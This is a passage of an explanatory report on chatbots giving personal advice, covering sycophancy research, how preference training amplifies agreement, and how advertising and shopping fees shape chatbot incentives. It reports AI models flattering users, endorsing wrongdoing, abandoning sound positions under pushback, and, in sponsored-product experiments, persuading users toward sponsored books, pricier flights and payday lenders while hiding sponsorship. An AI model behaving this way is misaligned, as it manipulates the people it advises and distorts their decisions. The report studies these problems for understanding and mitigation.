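Mild cases are often trivial. Claude might leave a mistaken statistic uncorrected, or a user might ask "should I send this now?" In severe cases, Claude might confirm a delusion about a government plot, or a user might hand over decisions in many areas of life. Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at Claude's rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

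These rates are approximate. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The model could have rated a conversation as moderate when a person would have called it mild.

Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or about society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software development. Software development accounted for about 40% of all conversations, so the overall rates understate how common the problem is when people seek personal guidance. In Anthropic's chart, the rate for business and finance is only about 1.2%, but that category probably includes a lot of office work as well as questions about people's own money.

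In most of the concerning conversations, users asked Claude for verdicts, with questions like "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?", and Claude called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" or told the users to leave. Users rarely pushed back. Some had few other people to ask. Among conversations that showed moderate or severe dependence on Claude, about a quarter involved users whose human support was absent or estranged, or who had rejected it. Most of the other users had some support, but with gaps.

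Far fewer conversations also showed signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs and sometimes acted on them, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, they appeared to have acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and then told it "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may never go back to tell the chatbot.

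In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values. People who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably, perhaps because they did not know the beliefs were false. Potentially harmful conversations became more common in the sample between late 2024 and late 2025. Users choose which conversations to rate, so the sample may not be typical and the increase is hard to explain.

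### When relying on a chatbot is reasonable

It can be rational to follow good advice without working everything out oneself. Patients take antibiotics on a doctor's word without reading the clinical trials, and most are better off for it. Sharma and colleagues do not count deference as harmful in itself, and they compare some lost skills to forgetting how to navigate by the stars once one has GPS. On this view, the high ratings may simply mean that Claude helped, and people in the British trial were right to follow advice that was nearly always harmless.

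The strength of this defence depends on how good the advice is. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) compared advice from chatbots with advice from users of Reddit, a discussion site where people vote on one another's replies. They collected 50 requests for help with self-discipline, along with the top-voted reply to each, another highly ranked human reply, and answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5. Then 161 people who worked as teachers, coaches, counsellors or in similar jobs rated the replies without knowing who or what had written them.

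The raters preferred answers from both GPT-4o and GPT-5 to even the top-voted human replies. They judged the models' answers more effective, clearer, more supportive and better tailored to the person, and the gap widened when they considered the likely benefit over several months. They often recognised which answers came from AI but preferred them anyway. GPT-4o did slightly better than the newer GPT-5 on almost every measure.

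Nobody in the experiment followed the advice, so the raters could judge only how good it looked. Kumar and colleagues call the raters experts but concede that the term may not technically apply, and the study did not assess the advice for safety. Length may also have helped the models. In a subset of 25 requests, GPT-4o's answers averaged 191 words and the top human replies averaged 113. For everyday problems like procrastination, the study is still decent evidence that asking a chatbot is at least as sensible as asking strangers online. It does not compare chatbots with a doctor, or with a friend who knows the person.

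Relying on advice that is good on average is sound only if people also have some protection when it is bad. Patients usually can't check a doctor's reasoning, but training, licensing and the threat of discipline give them some protection. Sharma and colleagues note that doctors, too, can disempower patients, which is one reason medical ethics puts such weight on patients' autonomy and interests. A chatbot has no licence to lose, so users have to do more of the checking themselves. Asking a pharmacist to confirm a dose, or rereading a drafted message the next morning, can be enough.

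Expertise also answers only part of many personal questions. An advisor may know how likely another round of chemotherapy is to extend a patient's life, and it makes sense to defer on that. But whether the extra months are worth the sickness depends on what the patient cares about. If a chatbot also judges whether they are worth it and the patient accepts its answer, the decision may reflect values the patient doesn't hold, even if the medical facts are accurate.

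Sound reliance means that people follow advice when it is better than what they would have done alone, can catch serious mistakes, and still decide according to their own values. Harmful deference means that they follow advice whether it is good or bad, or let the advisor decide what matters. The two can look identical in a transcript, since a user who replies "perfect, I'll send this" may have thought about the message carefully or not at all.

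The British trial could not separate them either. Its filter was meant to keep harmful advice from participants, so researchers had little chance to see whether they would have rejected it. The steady uptake at high stakes also doesn't settle the matter, because someone facing a big decision might check the advice with a friend and then follow it. A better test would randomly give people good or flawed advice on harmless questions and measure whether they follow the good advice more often. For decisions that depend on values, researchers would need to ask people months later whether they still stand by what they did.

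## How training on user approval makes chatbots agree too much

A woman asks a chatbot whether she was wrong to read her husband's messages. The chatbot could say that her suspicion was understandable, or that she broke his trust and ought to tell him. The answer she gets depends a good deal on how the developer trained the model, and much of that training rewards answers people like.

### From people's choices to a score

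Once a model can predict text, developers usually train it on example conversations so that it answers questions instead of just continuing them. Then comes preference training, often called reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one.
2. The developer trains a reward model on these choices. It gives every answer a score, and the kinds of answer people tend to choose get higher scores.
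3. The developer adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher, with a penalty if they move too far from those of the model it started as.

The second step commonly relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that how often answer A beats answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

chance that people prefer A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. Solving the formula for the gap gives:

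reward gap = ln(share who prefer A ÷ share who prefer B)

In the third step, a number called beta sets how heavy the penalty is. An idealised version of this problem has an exact solution, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to study why chatbots agree too much. Training multiplies the odds of A over B by an amount that depends on the reward gap and on beta:

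new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap ÷ beta)

Shapira and colleagues write beta the other way up, so that a larger value means a lighter penalty, but the result is the same.

### A worked example

Suppose the woman's question has only two possible answers, one that takes her side and one that doesn't, and that before preference training the chatbot gives each half the time. Of the people who compare them, 60% prefer the answer that takes her side. The reward gap is then ln(60 ÷ 40) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With beta at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of that answer by about 58. Even odds become 58 to 1, so the chatbot takes her side about 98% of the time.

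The trained chatbot almost always agrees with her, even though the raters were fairly evenly divided, because training rewards the higher-scoring answer every time and only the penalty limits how far the chatbot shifts toward it. If the penalty were ten times heavier, with beta at 1, the same votes would produce 60% agreement. At the original penalty, if 60% of raters had preferred the answer that told her she was wrong, agreement would fall to about 2%.

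The effect also depends on how often the chatbot took her side before training. If it did so 1% of the time, it would do so about 37% of the time afterwards, but if it started at 0.1%, it would reach only about 5%. Shapira and colleagues make the same point about factual questions, where a model that is already confident of the right answer barely shifts. A chatbot is less likely to start out that confident about whether someone should forgive her brother than about the capital of France.

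The example is much simpler than real training. A real question has countless possible answers, which differ in accuracy, length and clarity as well as in whose side they take. Reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons, and training only approximates the exact solution. Even when a majority prefers agreement, agreeing answers may not score higher on average, because a few that are so bad they lose almost every vote can outweigh many that win narrowly.

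### How far the mechanism explains real chatbots

Real reward models sometimes score replies that accept a user's mistake higher than replies that correct it. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies to each that accepted the mistake and 64 that corrected it. They scored the replies with publicly available reward models, and on roughly 30–40% of the questions the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Next, they had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the theory predicts, the more replies they chose from, the more often the selected reply agreed with the user on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and the less often it did so on the rest.

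Raters could look up the answers to most of these questions, but they can't check whether the woman should have read the messages, so they may have less reason to mark down an answer that takes her side. However, the experiment did not cover personal guidance.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer a mistaken answer because it feels more supportive or because they share the mistake. The researchers conjecture that this bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answers. A thumbs-up button under a chatbot's reply collects ratings this way.

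In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it. Users had posted examples of the chatbot praising absurd business plans and congratulating someone who reported stopping psychiatric medication. OpenAI later said that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, and that this weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Some of its own testers had raised concerns before the release.

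But most of the sycophancy may not come from preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small models whose developers had published a version from every stage of training. They ran three sycophancy tests on each, nine comparisons in all. After training on example conversations, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they would after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On a test of how chatbots respond to personal problems, for instance, OLMo 3's score rose from 53% to 84% after training on example conversations, and then to 88% after preference training.

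These increases are much smaller than the jump from 50% to 98% in the worked example, but they don't rule out human approval as a cause of sycophancy. Larger companies' chatbots wrote many of the example conversations, and those chatbots had themselves gone through preference training, so the three models could have learned a tendency to agree from them. Yang and colleagues also found that, in the data for all three models, the answers raters chose tended to be more sycophantic than the ones they rejected. The three models are far smaller than ChatGPT or Claude, and outsiders cannot repeat the test on commercial chatbots because it needs intermediate versions that their makers don't publish.

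The theory and the experiments with reward models show that preference training can amplify sycophancy, and it apparently did so in the GPT-4o update. It is still unclear how much of the sycophancy in today's chatbots is due to preference training.

### How often chatbots approve of what people did

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026), an influential study of sycophancy in personal advice, tested 11 models on three sets of prompts. It measured each model's action endorsement rate, the share of its clear verdicts that approve what the user did or plans to do.

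| Prompts | Number | Human rate | Average model rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Reddit posts whose author readers judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about deceptive, illegal or otherwise harmful actions | 6,560 | none given | 47% |

The 87% is an inference, made by adding 48 percentage points to the human rate of 39%. Cheng and colleagues write that models endorsed actions 48% more than humans did on general requests. They appear to mean percentage points, because their chart labels the 48% as the difference from the human rate. If they meant 48% of 39%, the models' rate would be about 58%.

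The Reddit posts come from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose posts where the community's verdict was yes. The models' answers contradicted that verdict about half the time.

Chatbots usually express approval indirectly. In an example from Stanford University (2026), a user asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model answered that the actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. A reader could easily mistake this for a neutral assessment.

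### Three experiments on what approval does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum. The community had blamed the poster in all four, but GPT-4o had not. Participants then read a reply that either approved of their actions or said they were in the wrong. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed either to approve or to disapprove.

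The table shows how much the approving reply changed scores compared with the disapproving one. The trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, stated author varied (801) | Own quarrel, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the quarrel | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
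| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the advisor's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the advisor's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The measure of willingness to repair combined three questions: whether the participant should apologise, do something to make things better, and change so that it would not happen again. The effects were smaller when people discussed their own quarrels, but still substantial. Based on the percentages that Cheng and colleagues report, people rated themselves at about 4.2 out of 7 for being in the right after talking to the disapproving chatbot, and about 5.2 after the approving one. Their willingness to repair was about 4.9 after the disapproving chatbot and 4.4 after the approving one.

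The replies also affected what participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. This may be partly because the approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

A warm tone made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make up. In the first experiment, half the replies sounded like a close friend and half like a machine, and approval had much the same effect in both. So making a chatbot sound more formal would probably not weaken the effect if it still took the user's side. However, Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, cite evidence that making a model's replies warmer can also make their content more sycophantic.

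Telling people that the advice came from an AI did not protect them either. In the second experiment, everyone read AI-written replies, but the researchers told half the participants that a person had written them. Those participants rated the replies as better and trusted them more, but were not detectably more influenced by them. People who knew the replies came from an AI were still swayed, much as people in the British trial followed advice they knew came from a language model. Samples of about 800 could miss a small difference, but the result counts against relying on labels as a safeguard.

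Approval had a stronger effect on people who thought the advisor was objective. Participants often described the approving chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and in the live chats they did so about as often as for the disapproving one. They seem to have had little idea that it would approve of anything they told it.

People also preferred the advisor that approved of them, which gives companies that depend on subscriptions or advertising a reason to leave sycophancy alone.

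### Weaknesses in the design

The human baseline has drawn the most criticism. It is 0% on the Reddit posts because the researchers kept only posts that the community had condemned, so some individuals may still have sided with the author. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, the biologist Shaoshuai Meng accepts the main findings but questions the comparison with humans. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes Meng's objection that popular online comments may not capture how people behave towards each other in real life, where humans are probably sycophantic too.

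Cheng and colleagues concede in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that no single human baseline is perfect, because people use a chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider all at once. They had compared chatbots with outsiders who had no stake in the quarrel, and they report that judgments from paid online workers gave similar results. They leave open whether the gap between chatbots and humans would be larger or smaller if the humans were close to the user. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, strangers affirmed people's plans in nearly half of conversations, but much less often than chatbots did.

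The endorsement rates also leave out most of what the models wrote. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) dropped replies that were neutral or only implicitly approving, because human annotators could not classify them reliably. For a typical model, that left 885 of the 3,027 general requests and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements. A model that usually gave balanced advice and occasionally a clear yes would therefore get a high score. The researchers report that models still endorsed actions far more than humans did when the dropped replies were counted in other ways. For the Reddit posts, they had the models answer with only the forum's abbreviation for guilty or not guilty, which is quite different from how people get advice.

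A more serious problem is that the experiments had no comparison group that received a balanced reply or no reply. In the live chats, the disapproving chatbot had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. The difference between the groups could therefore come from approval making people more self-righteous, condemnation making them more contrite, or both. The approving chatbot was at least realistic, since it endorsed users about as often as commercial models did. The researchers say they left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval.

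In the imagined quarrels, the Reddit verdict gives some reason to think participants should have apologised. The live chats had no comparable verdict, and the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous disputes. Some participants had presumably done nothing wrong and may have been right to feel less obliged to apologise.

Each participant had a single session and reported intentions straight afterwards, so the study does not show whether people who felt less willing to apologise actually apologised less. It also does not show whether the effect lasts or builds up, which a separate three-week study of sycophantic chatbots addresses. All the participants were in the United States, where norms about blame and apology may differ from those elsewhere.

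Finally, the models that Cheng and colleagues tested, between March and August 2025, are old. They included GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven models that anyone can download, some very small. The endorsement rates may no longer hold, but the results on how people respond to approval don't depend on which model produced it.

### Anthropic's attempt to reduce sycophancy

Companies can train against sycophancy once they look for it. In its April 2026 study, Anthropic used a Claude model to grade about 38,000 conversations in which people sought personal guidance. The grader checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept to its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

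This 9% isn't comparable to the 51% that Cheng and colleagues found on Reddit posts, because they selected cases in which approval was probably wrong. Anthropic counted all guidance conversations, including many in which the user had done nothing questionable.

Relationships were the subject of 12% of guidance conversations. Claude was sycophantic in 25% of these, so they accounted for roughly a third of all the sycophantic ones. Users also argued with Claude more often about relationships than about other subjects, in 21% of conversations compared with an average of 15%. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations when users pushed back and 9% when they did not. Anthropic thinks this is because Claude is trained to be empathetic and has only the user's side of the story.

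Anthropic built these patterns into the invented relationship problems it used to train new models. Unlike in the worked example, another copy of Claude scored the answers against the company's written principles, so the training did not depend on whether the person asking was pleased.

To test the result, Anthropic took real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic and had the new model continue them as if it had written the earlier replies. This is a hard test because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, and improved on other subjects too. In one conversation, a user asked whether some text messages were anxious and clingy. An older model changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the messages weren't clingy, but pointed out that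 the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

Anthropic acknowledges several limits. Much else changed between the two models, so the company can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data. Its automated grader may misclassify conversations, and people checked only a small subset. Claude's users aren't typical of the public, and transcripts don't show what users did afterwards. The halving was measured in the stress test, not in a new sample of ordinary conversations, so it doesn't show that the 25% has fallen to 12%. Anthropic also ran the test itself and graded it with its own model, so an independent test would carry more weight.

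### Sycophancy in more recent chatbots

Recent models do well on the older tests, which mostly checked whether a chatbot would drop a correct answer or accept a false premise. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found no sycophancy in 22 of 24 such comparisons. But in a test on ten personal quarrels, one of the same models accepted the user's slanted account in half its answers. That sample is tiny, but larger studies suggest the same pattern.

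Klem and Peters gave four chatbots 1,000 Reddit posts whose authors the community had blamed, and 1,000 quarrels told once from each side. They checked whether the chatbots validated the author's feelings, softened criticism, accepted the author's framing, or told both parties to the same quarrel that they were not at fault. They tested each chatbot both through the access that companies sell to software developers and in the version that the public uses. Combining the four measures gives these rates:

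| Chatbot | Developer access | Public app or website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Three of the four chatbots were more sycophantic in their public version than through developer access. Most published research relies on developer access, so it may understate the sycophancy that the public encounters. Companies add their own instructions to their public products, often to make them warmer, but Klem and Peters could not determine which feature was responsible.

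The combined rates overstate the problem because they include validating someone's feelings and phrasing criticism gently, which can be good advice. Telling both sides of a quarrel that they are right is harder to defend. DeepSeek did this in 82% of quarrels through developer access and in 43% on its public site. ChatGPT did it 24 percentage points more often in its public version than through developer access.

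Newer models still give in when users push back. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, had a language model play a user who argues, appeals to experience or just insists, over five messages. They ran 390 conversations with each of eight chatbots. Grok 4.6 was sycophantic in 26% of its conversations, GPT-6 Astra in 27% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64%. Five of the eight were sycophantic in roughly half or more of their conversations. The most common failure was abandoning a sound position when the user offered no new evidence. 94% of the failures came after the chatbot's first reply, so a test that stops after one question would miss most of them. Failures were most frequent on subjects like family and friends and least frequent on science and technology.

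These rates don't describe everyday use either. The researchers built the scenarios to provoke sycophancy and favoured versions that had already drawn sycophantic answers from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight chatbots they tested. About two thirds of the failures were mild, such as one flattering clause in otherwise sound advice. But the chatbots differed enough to suggest that developers have a good deal of control over how sycophantic their products are.

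Instructions alone can greatly reduce sycophancy. When Pulipaka and colleagues told the chatbots to put accuracy first, Gemini's rate fell from 64% to 7% and GPT-6 Astra's from 27% to 3%. The replies also became colder. In a separate set of 110 conversations, the share in which Gemini ignored or misrepresented what the user had confided, or overrode the user's choices, rose from 5.5% to 42%. A developer that trained only against sycophancy could produce a chatbot that judges a quarrel correctly but is no help to a user who is upset about it.

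A third set of instructions was to be both firm and warm. With these instructions, Gemini was sycophantic in 25% of conversations and GPT-6 Astra in 8%, and their replies were no colder. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned the instructions to their own scoring rules, so the instructions may work less well in other conversations.

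## How companies earn money from giving advice

Developers can make a chatbot less sycophantic, but whether they do depends partly on how they earn money. Every reply uses computing power, which costs money, and most ChatGPT users pay nothing. In 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling", but in January 2026 the company announced that it would test ads. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that internal documents had projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of the year.

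Chatbot companies can earn money from subscriptions, advertising, fees on purchases and the personal information users share. Each source gives a company a reason to prefer some answers over others, but this incentive alone isn't evidence that a company steers its users.

### Subscriptions

Anthropic gets its revenue from business contracts and paid subscriptions, according to the company's *Claude is a space to think*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of income: subscriptions, business products, access for software developers, and advertising.

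A company that sells subscriptions earns more when customers renew. For many tasks this gives it a reason to provide good answers, because someone whose chatbot keeps breaking his spreadsheet will notice and cancel. But someone who asks whether her husband is being unreasonable has no similar way to tell whether the answer is good, and she may renew because the chatbot took her side. A flat monthly fee does give the company little reason to prolong conversations, since each extra message adds to its costs and it profits most from customers who stay for years and send few messages.

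The sycophancy rates that Klem and Peters measured don't fit the idea that income alone decides how chatbots behave, which would mean that those without ads flatter people less. Google earns most of its money from advertising, yet its public chatbot was the least sycophantic of the four they tested, at 57%, compared with 64% for Anthropic's. Four chatbots are too few to settle the question, and they differ in many ways besides their makers' business models.

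### Advertising

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, adults on the free plan and Go, the cheapest paid plan, see labelled ads below the chatbot's answers. The more expensive plans have no ads. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages and features.

ChatGPT's advertising business was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. The rate reached $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), but it had been $2 billion before the holiday season and may fall back. The number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to over 100,000 by October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

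A language model helps choose the ads. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes how it works out what the user wants from several turns of conversation, not just the latest message. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) gives more of the process:

1. The system turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations of its content.
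2. It uses these to look for ads that might match.
3. A language model interprets the chat and nominates candidates.

When several ads qualify, OpenAI ranks them by a combination of factors that includes their relevance and how much the advertisers have bid.

The ads are handled separately from the model that writes the answer. By default, the model has no access to them, and OpenAI promises that advertisers have no influence over ChatGPT's replies. If the system works as OpenAI describes, a mattress company can pay to appear beneath advice about insomnia but can't pay to have ChatGPT recommend a mattress.

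Keeping ads separate from a chatbot's answers removes the most direct way for advertisers to influence its advice, but the company still decides how to train the chatbot, and it earns more when people see more ads. Anthropic argues that even separate ads would reward a company for keeping people talking and bringing them back, although the most useful conversation might be a short one. OpenAI says it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, but outsiders cannot easily check this because they don't see which measures it uses to choose between versions of a model.

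Advertising can also give companies a reason to improve their chatbots' answers. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of how chatbot companies set prices and advertising, points out that a more capable model better understands what a shopper needs and so helps match ads to the conversation. But if the free version becomes too good, fewer people will pay to avoid the ads. A company that sells both ads and subscriptions therefore has some reason to limit the quality of the free version, the one that people who cannot afford a professional are most likely to use.

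Other companies have made different choices. According to *Monetizing Intelligence*, Google uses both the person's question and the text of the generated answer to select ads for the AI summaries in its search results. An answer that discusses products therefore gives Google more to match ads to than one that suggests waiting a week. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the posts and ads they see on its apps, though not conversations about health, religion or politics. Anthropic has pledged to keep Claude free of ads, but says it will explain its reasons if it needs to revisit the decision.

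### Ads beside health and money questions

OpenAI has loosened its rules on where ads can appear in ChatGPT. When it launched ads, it promised to keep them away from "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". In April 2026, two months after the first ads appeared, it stopped blocking them by default from conversations about medical, legal and financial advice. OpenAI confirmed the change to Marketing Brew for its article *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*.

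OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), in the version of 20 November 2026, still rules out ads in many of the conversations where people are most vulnerable, including those about grief, loneliness, relationship distress, serious financial hardship and sensitive health conditions, and those that show an unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. In other conversations, American advertisers approved case by case may promote dietary supplements, medical tests, health insurance, credit cards, mortgages, personal loans and investment services. OpenAI doesn't accept ads for debt settlement, credit repair or unsupported medical treatments.

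Under these rules, a couple choosing between two mortgages could see an ad from a lender, but a man who cannot pay his rent should not. Many requests for personal guidance are harder to classify. A woman who asks whether a mole needs checking may or may not have a "sensitive health condition", and the software has to classify her question immediately. OpenAI's help page for users is more reassuring than its policy for advertisers because it rules out ads near "personal health" altogether.

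Ads now appear beside answers to some health questions. In tests by the marketing firm SE Ranking, ChatGPT showed ads on 28.69% of commercial healthcare prompts, compared with 2.64% for Google's AI Mode, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. Commercial prompts are the most likely to attract advertisers, so the rate for all health questions is probably much lower. An ad beneath an answer also doesn't show that the advertiser influenced the answer.

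Anthropic predicted this sort of loosening, arguing that advertising tends to expand once a company builds it into revenue targets. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has an interest in making this argument, but OpenAI's first year with ads fits the prediction.

### Shopping fees and personal disclosures

A company that takes a cut of purchases earns more when a conversation ends in a sale. When OpenAI introduced checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it said that merchants would pay a fee on each completed purchase and that the fee would not influence which products ChatGPT showed. However, when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT could rank them partly by whether they offered the new checkout.

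Whether an assistant earns money from sales may matter little to someone who has already decided to buy running shoes, but it matters more when the best advice is to buy nothing. Anthropic gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant with no commercial motive would ask about stress, surroundings and habits, whereas one that earned money from sales would have a reason to look for a chance to sell something. Anthropic also wants Claude to handle purchases and bookings, but only when the user starts the process.

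The information users disclose is valuable because it helps companies choose ads. OpenAI can use the current conversation and, if the user leaves personalisation on, past chats and stored memories. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks, not the conversations. OpenAI did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

A company that profits from what users disclose has a reason to make its chatbot easy to confide in. *Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust* (Olof-Ors and Smit, 2025) argues that human-like chatbots lead people to treat a commercial service as a relationship and so reveal more. The paper has no data on whether companies design chatbots for that purpose. Warmth and memory also improve advice, so a user cannot tell whether a company added them to help users or to profit from their disclosures.

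In January 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a separate part of ChatGPT where people can connect their medical records and fitness apps. Having someone's blood results can help a chatbot give more specific advice. It also makes the chatbot harder to leave, because a rival would have to start without them.

### Experiments with sponsored chatbots

The best evidence that a chatbot can steer purchases comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Each used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot based on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored", so someone choosing blindly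 would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
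| Chatbot tried to persuade and hid its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. When the chatbot tried to persuade participants without a warning, only 22% noticed any bias, but those who did could usually tell which books it was promoting.

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself to how often people chose sponsored books, but instructing the chatbot to persuade had a large effect. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot raised doubts about the others or described them without enthusiasm. Tailoring the pitch to the reader also predicted success, but less strongly. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so they can't be sure which ones influenced people's choices.

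Labels and a warning lowered the rate by 5.7 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant. Given the margin of error, the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to about 12 points. Salvi and colleagues also ran the labelled version two weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants, which makes the comparison somewhat less reliable. Even so, more than half of the people who knew the chatbot would promote certain books chose one of them.

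A free novel is a low-stakes choice, and people with no strong preference may happily take a suggestion. The participants did not seem to regret their choice. When they were offered a dollar instead of the book, between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no reliable difference between groups. Someone choosing a pension or a treatment has much more to lose and might resist a chatbot's suggestion more, or might rely on the chatbot more because the subject is harder.

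OpenAI's ads also differ from the persuasive versions in this experiment, because they appear below the answer and the chatbot does not argue for them. The experiment shows what would probably happen if a company told its chatbot to sell.

Many models will favour a sponsor's product when asked to. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) told 23 models to act as travel assistants and suggested, but did not require, that they favour certain airlines. The models then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at about half the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

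On average, the models pushed the more expensive flight on 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. They inferred users' wealth from details such as their jobs, which people readily mention when they ask for advice. A chatbot that knows more about its users could exploit them this way more precisely.

In another test, a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the model's instructions encouraged it to promote payday lenders if the user would benefit. These lenders offer short-term loans at very high cost. Wu and colleagues report results for ten models, nine of which suggested the lenders more than 60% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did. But when a user asked for a particular flight and Claude brought up a sponsored alternative, it almost never disclosed the sponsorship.

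In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated these tests on ten freely downloadable models and two older OpenAI ones. The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average. Their replies to the struggling user mentioned payday lenders or their loans in 96% of trials, and the two OpenAI models' replies did so every time. The researchers counted these mentions by keyword search, but a manual check suggested that few were warnings against the lenders.

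The same study found that shoppers can protect themselves by first asking for a neutral comparison table. Doing so cut sponsored recommendations from 47% to 1% for the downloadable models and from 53% to zero for OpenAI's. This works only for people who suspect they need it. It is also less useful to the borrower, because a table of payday lenders would help him find the cheapest one when he might be better off not using any of them.

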